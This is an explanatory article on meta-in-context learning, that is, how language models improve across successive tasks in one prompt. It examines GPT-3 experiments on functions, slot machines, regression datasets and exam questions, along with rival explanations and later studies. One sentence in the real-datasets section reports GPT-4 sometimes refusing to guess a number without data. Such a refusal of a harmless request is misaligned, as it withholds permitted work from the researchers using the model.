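# Meta-in-context learning: how language models get better at learning across successive tasks in one prompt

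## What is meta-in-context learning, and how can it be tested?

Meta-in-context learning is a reported effect in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that works through several different tasks in one prompt gets better at learning the later ones, although the model itself does not change. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) coined the name in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*. The name combines two older ideas, in-context learning and meta-learning.

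A language model is a neural network with up to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by having the network predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, but the model can still pick up a task from its prompt. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) give a three-line prompt as an example: "hello->bonjour", "thank you->merci" and "goodbye->". A capable model completes the last line with "au revoir". The two finished pairs are enough for it to do this without any instruction that mentions French or translation. In-context learning is this kind of improvement at a task from examples in the prompt, with the weights unchanged.

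*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, made the ability widely known. The researchers typically gave the model 10 to 100 examples, and found that larger models made better use of them. They deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from scratch or recognizes a pattern from its training. A model that completes the French prompt is surely recognizing a pattern, since "au revoir" appears many times in its training data. The answer is less obvious for an invented numerical function, and researchers still disagree about what the network does with its examples.

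Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is an older idea. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) traces the phrase "learning to learn" to the psychologist Harry Harlow in 1949 and applies it to cases where work on related tasks speeds up learning a new one. People do this readily. *Towards learning-to-learn* (2018) reports that they learn tasks that rotate the relation between input and output by varying amounts faster than tasks that change it arbitrarily, which suggests that they learn a general notion of rotation from the whole family. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) describes the usual approach in machine learning, in which an inner procedure learns a single task and an outer procedure adjusts the inner one, for example its starting point or step size, so that it performs well across many tasks. The outer procedure is training, which changes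 the network's weights so that it learns a new task faster.

Brown and colleagues applied this picture to language models, with training on text as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a further loop between them, or as Lampinen and colleagues put it, they nested another outer loop of tasks inside the context. Learning can then take place at three levels:

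- Training changes the weights, and its results stay with the model in every later conversation.
- Learning across tasks happens inside one prompt. Examples of finished tasks alter how the model handles the next task, and the benefit disappears when the prompt does.
- Learning within a task is ordinary in-context learning from examples of the task at hand.

Meta-in-context learning is an improvement in learning within a task that comes from learning across tasks, without any further training.

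MetaICL, despite its similar name, is a training method, which Min, Lewis and colleagues introduced in *MetaICL* (2021). They took GPT-2 Large, a model with 770 million weights, and divided 142 language datasets in several ways into training tasks and test tasks. Each training sequence held 16 solved examples and one more to solve, all from a single task, and the method adjusted the weights to make the right answer to the last one more likely. The resulting model learned unfamiliar tasks from a prompt better than the original did. When trained on large datasets and tested on small ones, it scored 43.3 on average, against 38.2 for the original. But the model learned from the many tasks through changes to its weights, and the prompt at test time still held only one task. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) continues in this direction, reporting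 that reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, improved models' ability to learn from interaction during use, on tasks absent from the training. In meta-in-context learning, the weights stay the same, and whatever the earlier tasks teach has to reach the new task through the text of the prompt. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest combining the two by testing whether a model with MetaICL's training would also gain more from a series of tasks.

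### The design of the 2023 experiments

Part of the motive for studying meta-in-context learning came from psychology. In the first version of their paper, Coda-Forno and colleagues note that a person in a psychological experiment usually solves many problems in succession, whereas researchers tend to give a language model each problem in isolation, a contrast they credit to Andrew Lampinen. By the twentieth problem, the person has practiced on nineteen others and the model on none, so their scores are hard to compare. How much this matters depends on the task. In *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), a test of mental imagery, OpenAI's o3 had a mean score of 3.18 with all the problems in one context and 3.11 with a fresh context for each, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.71).

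The main model in 2023 was text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that newer models have long since surpassed. In the simplest experiment, it predicted the outputs of imaginary machines. The prompt begins with a description of five machines that each turn an input x into an output y, including the sentence "Each machine implements a different function." The data for each machine then appear under a separate heading. In the paper's example, the entries under "Machine 5" are x = 52, y = −209; x = 18, y = −138; and x = 60, with y left blank for the model to predict. Each machine is one task, and each prediction is one trial.

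A run begins with a single input to machine 1. The model has no data yet, so it has to guess the output. The experimenters record the error, add the true output to the prompt and ask about the next input. After five trials they move on to machine 2, leaving the data from machine 1 in the prompt. The run ends with the fifth trial of machine 5, its twenty-fifth question, when the prompt holds 24 completed pairs. They then repeat the procedure with new machines so that lucky and unlucky draws average out. A second experiment follows the same plan with slot machines. Each task is a visit to a casino with two machines, and the history in the prompt shows the points that the model's own choices have earned.

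The model is queried at every step, so each error has a trial number and a task number. In the example above, the prompt already contains two points from machine 5. They lie on a line that falls by about 2.1 for every unit of x, so a learner that assumes straight lines would fill the blank with roughly −226. Without those points, it could only have reached that answer by luck. If the average error falls from trial 1 to trial 5 of the same machine, the examples from that machine have helped, which is in-context learning.

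Comparing error across tasks requires keeping the trial number the same. On trial 3 of both machine 1 and machine 5, the model has seen exactly two points from the current machine. The experimenters draw all the machines at random from one distribution, so the fifth is on average no easier than the first. However, the prompt for machine 5 also contains data from the four earlier machines. If the error is lower on machine 5, those data have helped the model predict a function that none of the earlier machines computes, which is the meta effect. GPT-3's error fell both across trials within a task and across tasks.

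To measure how much error fell across trials and across tasks, Coda-Forno and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts error from trial number and task number. A negative coefficient for task number means that error was lower on later tasks, on average, but it does not show where in the task the gain arose. A model that makes a better first guess and then learns at the same rate as before can produce the same coefficient as one that starts as badly as before but improves faster. Distinguishing the two requires the full curves of error by trial for early and late tasks. The paper also plots these, though they do not settle every question about the cause.

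### Rival explanations

Coda-Forno and colleagues favor the explanation that the model acquires a better prior. A prior is what a learner expects of a task before seeing any data from it. Suppose the first four machines all produced lines that start near −100 and fall by about two per unit. A learner that noticed this could answer −204 for machine 5 at x = 52 without any data from that machine, and the true value in the example is −209. Without the first four machines, it might just as easily have answered 52.

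Hierarchical Bayesian inference is the standard statistical account of how a learner should acquire such expectations. Bayesian inference revises a prior in the light of data, and the hierarchical kind does this on two levels, as Baxter (2020) explains in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*. The learner does not know the distribution that tasks come from, but it starts with a set of candidate distributions. Data from several tasks make some candidates more credible than others, and the learner uses this revised view as its prior for the next task. It therefore carries over knowledge about the kind of task, but not the particulars of each one. For example, *Actively learning to learn causal relationships* (2022) models how people work out which objects in a set, called "blickets", bring about an effect. The next task has different objects, so knowing which ones were blickets does not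 help, but the rule linking blickets to the effect may well have the same form. The model therefore uses its conclusions about that form as the next prior. Baxter notes that the learner can only choose among the candidates it started with, so some guesswork about the environment always remains.

Another possibility is that earlier tasks improve the learning procedure, meaning what the model does with new data. With slot machines, this could be a change in how often the model tries the less familiar machine. A better prior can lower the starting error on later tasks, but it can also speed up improvement within them, so faster improvement alone does not show that the procedure has changed. For example, a learner whose prior is that all machines draw straight lines needs only two well-spaced points to predict the rest, while a learner with no assumption about shape needs many more. The first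 learner's error drops much faster, yet both may apply the same rule to their data. In Baxter's Bayesian model, the rule never changes, and the amount of information needed to learn each task still shrinks as tasks accumulate.

A less impressive explanation is pooling, in which the model treats all the data in the prompt as though they came from one task. It would ignore the headings, fit a single line through every point and predict from that line. This works fairly well when the machines are similar, and it can lower the average error after the first task, just as a better prior would. It works much less well when a new machine differs from the old ones. Suppose the earlier machines' lines fall by two per unit of x and the fifth machine's line falls by three. After two well-spaced points from the fifth machine, a learner that uses the old machines only as a prior will follow the new line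 closely, because the experiment adds very little noise. A pooling learner will fit one line to twenty old points and two new ones, and at x = 60 it will miss by 50 units or so.

Sharing some information between tasks is reasonable, and hierarchical methods are designed to do it. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, states that observations from similar contexts should count for more when the current context is rare and when contexts tend to behave alike. A learner that follows this principle relies on data from the old machines at first, then relies on them less as it gathers data on the new one.

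Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) tested for pooling in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of 20 related datasets followed by a target dataset. They then held a target problem fixed at five data points and changed the datasets that came before it. They compared the network's predictions with those of two statistical models, one given the true prior and one that wrongly pooled all the data. The network's predictions were much closer to those of the model with the true prior. So a transformer can keep earlier tasks separate from the current one, at least after training on this kind of sequence, with special markers to distinguish the earlier datasets from the target. GPT-3 was trained on ordinary text, so the result may not apply to it.

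In other small transformers, earlier tasks can make predictions on later ones worse. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, trained models on linear and quadratic functions but never on a sequence that switched between the two. At test time, they put up to 20 linear examples before up to 20 quadratic ones. Adding more linear examples made the quadratic predictions worse, while adding more quadratic examples reduced this effect with diminishing returns. A gain in GPT-3 is therefore more informative than it would be if extra examples always helped.

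The most modest explanation is that the model picks up little more than the format or range of the answers. After four machines whose outputs are mostly negative numbers in the hundreds, it could guess −200 for the fifth without having learned anything about functions. It would have a kind of prior over the answers, but not over how they depend on x. Work on classification, where the model must choose a label for a text, gives good reason to take this possibility seriously. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones from the same set. Across 12 models, performance mostly dropped by no more than 5 percentage points. Much of the benefit of examples came from showing which labels were possible, what the texts were like and how the sequence was laid out. The drop was smallest, under one point, for the MetaICL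 model, so training across many tasks had apparently made it even less sensitive to which label went with which text.

More recent evidence from *In-Context Fixation* (2026) also suggests that random labels are harmless only if they come from the right set. Models shown examples labeled with five nonsense words put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those words and less than 0.2 percent on the ordinary label "dog". Accuracy fell to 12 percent or lower when every example had the same label.

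When the tasks are numerical functions, an experimenter can control for this by shuffling the outputs within each earlier task. Shuffling preserves the format and the range of values but destroys the functions, so any part of the gain that remains cannot come from having learned the functions.

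## What changed as GPT-3 worked through functions and slot machines?

At the start of the function task, GPT-3 was strongly biased toward positive outputs that rise with the input. Coda-Forno and colleagues noticed this in preliminary runs and chose machines that went against the bias. Each machine computed y = ax + b, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, for inputs between 0 and 100. The slope a came from a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the intercept b from one with mean −100 and standard deviation 1. The researchers ran the sequence of five machines 100 times. They set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero so that it always gave its most probable answer.

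The effect had a good chance of appearing with these machines because GPT-3 had a large error to correct on the early ones. GPT-3 would have had less to learn from rising lines.

In the regression of error on trial number and task number, the coefficients were −30.6 for trial and −13.3 for task, each ±3.1. Both variables run from one to five, so the coefficients are comparable. Moving to the next task reduced error a little under half as much as seeing one more data point within the same task. Error also fell across tasks with quadratic functions in place of linear ones.

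The paper labels the plotted errors as mean squared error, but they look more like absolute errors. The axis ends near 200, while a learner that always guessed zero would have a mean squared error of about 47,000. Even a learner that knew the exact distribution of the machines would average a squared error of about 3,300 on its first guess, because it could not know the new machine's slope. In absolute terms, always guessing zero misses by about 200 on average, which fits the axis. The direction of the effect is the same either way, but its size is only interpretable if the errors are absolute, which the estimates below assume.

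### What a learned prior is worth

Suppose a machine computes y = −2x − 100, and the prompt contains one point from it, x = 50 and y = −200. The learner must then predict y at x = 80. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so the prediction depends on the learner's prior. A learner whose prior matches the distribution of machines predicts −260, which is correct. It would do nearly as well on a machine with an unusual slope, because every intercept is close to −100 and one point is then enough to estimate the slope.

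Coda-Forno and colleagues compared GPT-3 with Bayesian linear regression, which fits a line by combining the data with a prior. Their default version gave the slope and the intercept standard normal priors, which made values more than a few units from zero very unlikely. With noise of one unit, this model fits the −200 almost entirely through the slope, which it estimates at about −4, and predicts about −320 at x = 80. After it is updated with the correct answer there, its estimate of the intercept is still only about −9. At x = 10 it would then predict about −42, while the true value is −120.

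On the first machine, GPT-3 matched or slightly beat this baseline. Coda-Forno and colleagues found this notable because nobody had told GPT-3 that the functions were linear. But if they ran the baseline on unscaled data, it was easy to beat, because the true intercepts lay about 100 standard deviations from its prior mean. Ordinary least squares, which has no prior, recovers the line almost exactly from two well-spaced points.

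For the same reason, a learned prior should help mainly on trials 1 and 2, when the learner has seen at most one point from the current machine. A quadratic function has three unknowns, so the advantage should last through trial 3.

A better first guess alone could account for most of the reported gain. A learner that expects y = x, roughly GPT-3's initial bias, would miss the first output by 250 on average, while one with the correct prior would miss by about 40. Averaged over the five trials of a task, the difference is 42 units per trial. That is an improvement of about 10 units for each step from the first task to the fifth, compared with the reported coefficient of 13.3. GPT-3 could therefore have improved this much with little change in how it handled new data.

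Pooling would improve the first guess by a similar amount. But on the fifth trial a pooling learner would still miss by around 40 units, while a learner with the correct prior would be almost exact, and its error would average about 10 units over the whole task. The paper plots GPT-3's average error for each task on an axis marked from 40 to 80, so even on the last task GPT-3 did clearly worse than a learner with the correct prior. These averages do not rule out pooling. Neither does the finding that similar tasks helped more, because both explanations predict it.

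### Measuring the prior

Coda-Forno and colleagues also tried to observe the prior directly. Before each new machine, they asked GPT-3 to predict outputs for 20 evenly spaced inputs and fed each answer back into the prompt as though it were real data. They raised the temperature to one, so the answers varied from run to run, and discarded any answer of 10,000 or more in absolute value. Each run produced one possible curve, drawn from the model's predictions before it had any data from that machine.

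Before the first machine, these curves mostly rose and were positive. After two machines, they fell and were negative, like the true functions. The intercept took a little longer to shift, going from around zero to around −100 after three machines.

If GPT-3 were a consistent Bayesian learner, this procedure would draw functions at random from its prior. But language models also tend to continue patterns, so if the first few answers happen to fall in a line, the rest may extend it. The curves would then look more regular than the model's predictions for any single output would imply.

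In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used a method less exposed to this problem. They gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. A program then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and the next prompt asked the same question about a man of that age. They ran 100 of these chains, each with 12 steps. If a Bayesian learner samples its answers, the starting age matters less as the chain continues, and the distribution of predictions approaches the learner's prior. The method still relies on the assumption that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference.

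Zhu and Griffiths also checked whether the priors they recovered could predict GPT-4's answers to other questions about the strength of causes. For causes that prevent an effect, the predictions of a model using the recovered prior correlated with GPT-4's judgments at 0.79, against 0.72 for a model that treated all strengths as equally likely. For causes that produce an effect, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.85. A similar check on GPT-3 would use its elicited lines to predict its answers on the actual trials.

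Researchers can also infer a model's prior from its ordinary predictions, without asking special questions. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 points from random curves and calculated how probable the models' predictions were under different assumptions about the curves' smoothness. The predictions were most probable under the roughest assumption. However, rough assumptions make a wide range of answers fairly probable, and even predictions from a statistical model that assumed smooth curves were more probable under the rough assumption. After the researchers corrected for this, the Qwen predictions were in some cases more probable under smoother assumptions.

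GPT-3's shift from rising to falling lines is large enough that flaws in the method are unlikely to explain it. Coda-Forno and colleagues also write that they "empirically confirmed" that GPT-3 improves by adapting its priors, but their data show only that the elicited curves and the errors changed over the same sequence of tasks.

### Slot machines

In the second experiment, GPT-3 visited five casinos and made ten choices in each, and the researchers repeated this sequence 500 times. Every casino had two new slot machines, labeled with random letters. Each machine's average payout came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, and its individual payouts varied around that average with a standard deviation of about 5.7. GPT-3 saw only the payout of the machine it chose, so it had to balance choosing the machine that looked best so far (exploitation) against trying the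 other one to learn more (exploration).

Regret measures how much a choice costs. It is the average payout of the best machine minus the average payout of the chosen one. If two machines pay 5 and −3 on average, choosing the second has a regret of 8, even if it happens to pay well that time. Four strategies matter for the analysis:

- A greedy player always chooses the machine with the higher estimated payout.
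- Boltzmann exploration usually chooses that machine too, but sometimes picks the other, and does so more often when the estimates are close.
- An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus to each estimate that grows with its uncertainty, so a little-used machine can win despite a lower estimate.
- Thompson sampling draws a random value for each machine from the range that the player considers plausible and chooses the highest draw. Its choices become more random when the player is less certain.

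Within a casino, GPT-3's regret fell over the first four trials and then leveled off. In the first casino, it did worse than both a greedy player and a UCB algorithm. After four casinos, it matched the greedy player and did slightly worse than UCB.

The regression coefficients were −0.221 for trial number and −0.031 for task number, both with a margin of 0.012. The researchers appear to have standardized all the variables, measuring each in units of its own standard deviation, because the margins are equal and their size fits such an analysis. Raw coefficients, in points of regret per trial or per casino, would have had different margins because there were ten trials but only five casinos. If so, one more trial lowered regret about three and a half times as much as one more casino. Task number explained only about 0.1 percent of the variation in regret from choice to choice, though much of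 that variation comes from chance differences between machines and would remain under any strategy.

Before each casino, Coda-Forno and colleagues asked GPT-3, "how rewarding do you expect machine X to be?" Before the first casino, the answers had a mean of 545 and a standard deviation of 6,359, so a few enormous numbers probably dominated them. By the end, the mean was 6.49 and the standard deviation 4.41. The true mean was zero, and the true spread of the machines' averages was nearly twice as large as in GPT-3's answers, though Coda-Forno and colleagues describe the match as close. Part of the gap may come from the payouts GPT-3 had seen, since a player who favors the better of two machines sees mostly that machine's payouts, which average about 4.5 in this experiment. GPT-3 had clearly learned the rough scale of the rewards, which is less than learning their distribution.

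### A new strategy or better expectations?

The slot machines also allowed the researchers to examine how GPT-3 made its choices. They used a probit model, a regression that predicts the probability of choosing one of two options:

P(first machine) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

V is the difference between the estimated payouts of the two machines. RU, relative uncertainty, is how much less certain the first machine's estimate is than the second's. TU is the total uncertainty about both. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. A sum of zero gives 50 percent, and a sum of one gives 84 percent. A positive w₁ means that choices favor the machine with the higher estimated payout, as in Boltzmann exploration. A positive w₂ means that choices favor the less certain machine, as in UCB. A positive w₃ means that choices follow the estimated payouts more closely when total uncertainty is low, as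 in Thompson sampling.

In people, all three weights are positive. In *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020) fitted the same model to the choices of 31 volunteers. The volunteers knew in advance which machines gave variable payouts. They leaned toward the uncertain machine and chose more randomly when both were uncertain.

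GPT-3's weight on V was positive (0.307), but the other two weights were negative. It avoided the less certain machine (−0.160), and the printed weight on V/TU was −0.400. With its stated margin of 0.025, the V/TU weight should have a z-score near −31, but the paper gives −5.393. That z-score and margin would fit a weight of about −0.07. Coda-Forno and colleagues printed the same mismatched numbers in their first version, in May 2023. The weight is negative either way, but its printed size could be off by a factor of almost six.

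Two of these weights changed over the casinos. The weight on V grew (interaction with task number 0.128), so GPT-3 chose the better-looking machine more consistently. The interaction for relative uncertainty was smaller, at 0.046, and Coda-Forno and colleagues describe it as a slight increase in UCB-based decisions. If they standardized task number here too, as the margins suggest, the weight on V rose from about 0.13 in the first casino to 0.49 in the fifth, while the weight on relative uncertainty rose from about −0.23 to −0.10. GPT-3 would then have avoided the more uncertain machine less by the end, but never given it the bonus that defines UCB.

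Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the earlier tasks reshaped GPT-3's learning strategy, but better expectations can make the same strategy look different. Suppose the first machine in a casino pays 4.2 points. A greedy player who expects machines to pay zero on average will stay with it, while a greedy player who expects several hundred will switch to the other machine. In the probit analysis, the second player would appear to act against the evidence, because the researchers calculated V and the uncertainties from the observed payouts with a separate statistical model, not from GPT-3's own expectations. As that player's expectations became more realistic, the weight on V would rise even though the player still followed the same rule.

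However, the weights on uncertainty do not fit this simple explanation. A player with inflated expectations should prefer the machine it has not tried, particularly in the early casinos, but GPT-3 did the opposite. Its stated expectations may have had little influence on its choices. A different kind of expectation could still explain the change. If GPT-3 learned from the earlier casinos that payouts are a fairly reliable guide to which machine is better, it would follow them more closely in later ones.

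GPT-3's early play may also reflect a habit of repeating earlier choices. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found this habit in the smallest version of Google's Gemma 2, which has 2 billion parameters. When one action appeared many times in the prompt, the model nearly always chose it again, whatever reward it had brought. The 27-billion-parameter version mostly lacked this habit but was still greedy, trying only about 65 percent of the options when it had ten options and 50 steps. If GPT-3 began with a tendency to repeat itself and lost some of it over the casinos, its choices would follow payouts more and avoid uncertainty less, which matches the pattern in the weights. This would be a real change in how it used new data, but nobody has tested for it in these experiments.

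More consistent exploitation also doesn't always mean better learning. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models on games with five machines. One method rewarded the model for making the same choice as a UCB algorithm. In the first 50 trials, this raised the 7-billion-parameter version's share of greedy choices from 49 to 85 percent and its average reward from 0.55 to 0.92. But in 7.8 percent of runs, the trained model never chose the best machine again between trial 50 and trial 300. This never happened with the untrained model.

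Schmied and colleagues, by contrast, found that training by reward made the smallest Gemma model explore more. The results may differ because that model started out very greedy, while the larger Qwen model started out exploring widely. Both studies changed the models' weights, so their results can be compared with GPT-3's behavior but don't show what caused it.

Chen and colleagues' results also show that the length of a game matters. Over the first 50 trials, a purely greedy player earned as much as UCB, 0.91 per trial, even though it had permanently abandoned the best machine in a quarter of the runs. By trial 300, it had fallen behind, at 1.01 against 1.04. GPT-3 had only ten trials in each casino, too few for the loss from abandoning a good machine to show.

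## Does the effect hold for other models, real data and dissimilar tasks?

The function and slot-machine results come from one model, text-davinci-002. When Coda-Forno and colleagues gave the function task to three smaller GPT-3 models, none improved across tasks. They also tested five open-weight models. Mpt-30b showed the effect, but Falcon-40b and the Llama-2 models did not.

They speculate that training with a longer context window helps. The window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). It was 8,000 tokens for mpt-30b and 4,096 for Llama-2. But text-davinci-002 counts against this idea, since its window was only about 4,000 tokens. The data for five machines also take up only a few hundred tokens, so none of the models can have run out of room.

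The negative results are also hard to generalize, because the researchers chose downward-sloping lines to contradict the expectations of text-davinci-002. Llama-2 might have shown an effect on slot machines that contradicted its own expectations.

### Real datasets

For a more realistic test, Coda-Forno and colleagues started with 60 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number from several measurements. They dropped the 18 datasets with fewer than five input variables and kept the five most predictive variables in each of the others. They rescaled all inputs and outputs to run from −1 to 1. Each prompt then gave GPT-3 five data points from each of five randomly chosen datasets, one dataset at a time.

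GPT-3 again improved within and across tasks. By the fifth dataset it matched Bayesian linear regression and did slightly worse than a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. These are weak baselines here, because four data points are too few to determine the effects of five variables and neither baseline had seen the earlier datasets.

Most of the improvement was in GPT-3's first guess on a new dataset, before it had seen any data from that set. GPT-3 wasn't told that outputs lay between −1 and 1, and at first it often answered with a number at or beyond the edge of this range. After four datasets, such answers were much rarer. This fits the modest explanation that the model mainly picks up the range of the answers.

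OpenAI released GPT-4 while this work was under way, and the researchers repeated the experiment with it. GPT-4 also benefited from earlier datasets, but it did slightly worse than GPT-3 both with and without them. The first guess was again part of the problem. GPT-4 sometimes refused to name a number without data, so the researchers added an instruction to sample one from its prior.

### Task similarity

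Coda-Forno and colleagues suspected that learning the range was only part of the explanation, and that earlier tasks help more when they resemble the new one. For the real datasets, they measured how close each data point was to the points from earlier tasks. Error was lower when similarity was greater (coefficient −0.147 ± 0.020), and the relation was at least as strong for GPT-4 (−0.196 ± 0.024).

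However, a data point near the middle of the range is close to most other points, and it may also be easier to predict regardless of the earlier tasks. To check this, the researchers could have measured each point's similarity to datasets that were not in the prompt. If that similarity predicted error equally well, the earlier tasks would not be the reason for the lower error.

In the function task, they measured similarity by the distance between the machines' slopes and intercepts. When they added this measure to the regression, the effect of task number disappeared. They take this to suggest that only similar tasks reduced the error.

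That conclusion is doubtful, because all the machines come from the same distribution. Machine 5 is on average no closer to the machines before it than machine 2 is to machine 1. From the second machine on, average similarity should therefore be unrelated to task number, and adding it to the regression should barely change the task effect. The effect can only have disappeared because of how the analysis treated the first machine, which has no predecessors. The researchers do not explain whether they gave it a low similarity score, which would make their measure partly reflect whether there were any earlier tasks, or left it out, which would also exclude any gain between the first machine and the second.

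Another weakness of the distance measure is that it counts a unit of slope the same as a unit of intercept, although at x = 50 a unit of slope changes the output by 50 and a unit of intercept changes it by 1. About 98 percent of the lines sloped downward, so even the least similar ones were much alike. The slot-machine data also showed a strong effect of similarity, measured by the machines' average payouts, but those tasks also came from one distribution, so neither experiment can show what happens when the earlier tasks are of a different kind.

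### Exam questions and the answer format

The last experiment in the 2023 paper mixed subjects from the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Coda-Forno and colleagues began the prompt with three solved questions from each of two subjects. GPT-3 then answered a question in a third subject after zero, one or two solved questions from that subject. The questions from the first two subjects helped most when there were no solved questions from the third, raising accuracy by 22.4 percentage points to 55.1 percent.

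Without any examples, accuracy was therefore about 33 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. GPT-3 may have been able to answer many more of the questions but failed to give its answers as a single letter, the expected form. Every MMLU question has the same layout, so six solved questions on anatomy and physics would show this form as well as six on algebra, though they would hardly help with the algebra itself.

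The researchers added a comparison in which all six solved questions came from the same subject as the test question, intending it as an upper limit on what earlier tasks could contribute. This comparison can show whether questions from the same subject help more than others, but it cannot isolate the effect of the answer format, because both sets of questions use the same format. A better control would keep the format and give the solved questions random answers.

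A study of other models makes the format explanation more plausible. Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*, described two different tasks in each prompt and placed one solved example from the source task before a question from the target task. They combined ten source tasks with five target tasks. Compared with no example, the solved example raised accuracy by an average of 107 percent for Llama-2 7B, 18.6 percent for Llama-2 13B and 3.2 percent for GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003).

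The 107 percent is a relative increase, from 18.4 to about 38 percent correct. Without an example, Llama-2 7B scored between 4 and 8 percent on three sets of multiple-choice questions, far below what guessing would give, evidently because it was not answering with a letter. A single example of sorting news by topic raised its scores on these sets to between 27 and 45 percent. Llama-2 13B had the same problem. It answered one question with "fluorescence", which was correct, but the scoring required the letter D.

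GPT-3.5 had little trouble with the format. Almost all of its average gain came from one target task, judging the sentiment of financial news, where accuracy rose from 57.5 percent to an average of about 73 percent over the ten source tasks. On the other four targets, average accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to two points.

Format alone does not explain some of the results. When Chatterjee and colleagues gave the examples random labels, accuracy fell to near chance, so the content of the examples mattered too. Choosing a source example close in meaning to the target question also helped. Adding more source examples did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse, whereas the 2023 paper reports a steady gain across five tasks.

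Their most relevant test added one solved example from the target task. If an earlier task improves learning, it should still help when the model has an example to learn from. With that example in the prompt, however, the average benefit across all 50 pairs disappeared. Adding the earlier task changed accuracy from 45.2 to 44.4 percent for Llama-2 7B, from 65.5 to 62.6 for Llama-2 13B and from 74.8 to 74.9 for GPT-3.5. Some pairs did gain, especially when the source task was also multiple choice.

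### Many tasks in one prompt

Xu, Ye and Ren (2024) used much longer prompts in *Stress-Testing Long-Context Language Models with Lifelong ICL and Task Haystack*. They put the instructions and examples for 16 classification tasks, such as detecting clickbait or puns, into one prompt. At the end they repeated one task's instruction and gave the model a new text to classify. They compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy when the prompt held only that task's examples.

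| Model | 1 example per class: one task | 1 example per class: 16 tasks | 8 examples per class: one task | 8 examples per class: 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.9 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 74.2 |
| Llama-2-7B (80k) | 47.6 | 60.0 | 59.8 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.7 | 81.2 | 85.2 | 83.3 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 78.0 | 79.1 | 77.9 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.8 | 87.4 | 87.5 | 89.1 |

With eight examples per class, the other 15 tasks lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by six points and raised GPT-4o's by 1.6. Most of the 14 models Xu and colleagues tested lost accuracy, but GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash gained at every number of examples. The version of Llama-2 in the table gained over 12 points with one example per class and less than two with eight. It had not been trained to follow instructions, so the other tasks may simply have shown it how to respond.

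This mainly tests recall, because the model has to find the relevant examples in a prompt of up to 32,000 tokens and ignore the rest. Length itself also hurts performance, since Mistral-7B also did worse when the researchers put unrelated essays before the examples. Other tasks could therefore help, but by less than the added length hurts.

One of their control conditions, called Remove, is closer to meta-in-context learning. It leaves out the test task's own examples, so the model sees only the other 15 tasks before the new instruction. Mistral-7B scored 3.4 points higher in this condition than with no examples at all, about a third of the 10.5 points it gained from four examples per class of the test task alone. For FILM-7B, the other model in this comparison, the reported scores imply a gain of only about 0.2 points. Because Remove includes no examples from the test task, it measures a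 better starting point and not faster learning.

Earlier tasks can also do harm in short prompts. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, gave chat models six correctly answered questions from one task and then a question from another. When the earlier turns were news summaries and the new question was abstract algebra from MMLU, accuracy fell for all four models, relative to their accuracy with no earlier turns:

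- GPT-3.5 lost 10.4 percent, though with a margin of 11.3.
- GPT-4 lost 7.6 percent.
- Llama-2 7B lost 19.3 percent.
- Mistral-7B lost 22.6 percent.

Other task switches had mixed results. After six film reviews to classify as positive or negative, Mistral-7B did 12.2 percent better at algebra and Llama-2 7B did 13.1 percent worse. When film reviews were the new task, most changes were under 3 percent.

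Gupta and colleagues also asked language models to rank how different the tasks were, and found only a weak correlation between this ranking and the loss. The same switch between tasks could help one model and hurt another. This is some evidence against the idea that similarity decides whether earlier tasks help, at least when similarity means how alike two tasks seem in general. Chatterjee and colleagues had more success comparing tasks by the internal activity of Llama-2 models as they processed the written task descriptions. In 80 percent of cases, the source task whose activity was most similar to the target task's was also the one that helped most.

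### Newer models

No one appears to have published a replication of the 2023 experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer test is *EvaLearn* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and Chinese university researchers, in which models solve seven related problems in a row. Before each new problem, the model sees the earlier ones, its own solutions and detailed feedback on them. Five of nine models did better than when they solved each problem separately, and four did worse. OpenAI's o3-mini rose by 10.5 points to 64.8 percent, while DeepSeek-R1 fell by 9.3 points to 46.4 percent. The two had scored almost the same when solving the problems separately, so general ability does not explain the difference.

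Results also varied by subject. GPT-4o gained 18 points in mathematics but nothing overall, and seven of the nine models got worse at summarizing. Unlike the list of finished tasks in the 2023 design, the feedback in *EvaLearn* can point out a specific mistake. *EvaLearn* also allows only one attempt at each problem, so there is no learning curve within a task to compare. In *Artificial Phantasia*, the mental-imagery test described earlier, keeping earlier problems in the context made no significant difference to o3.

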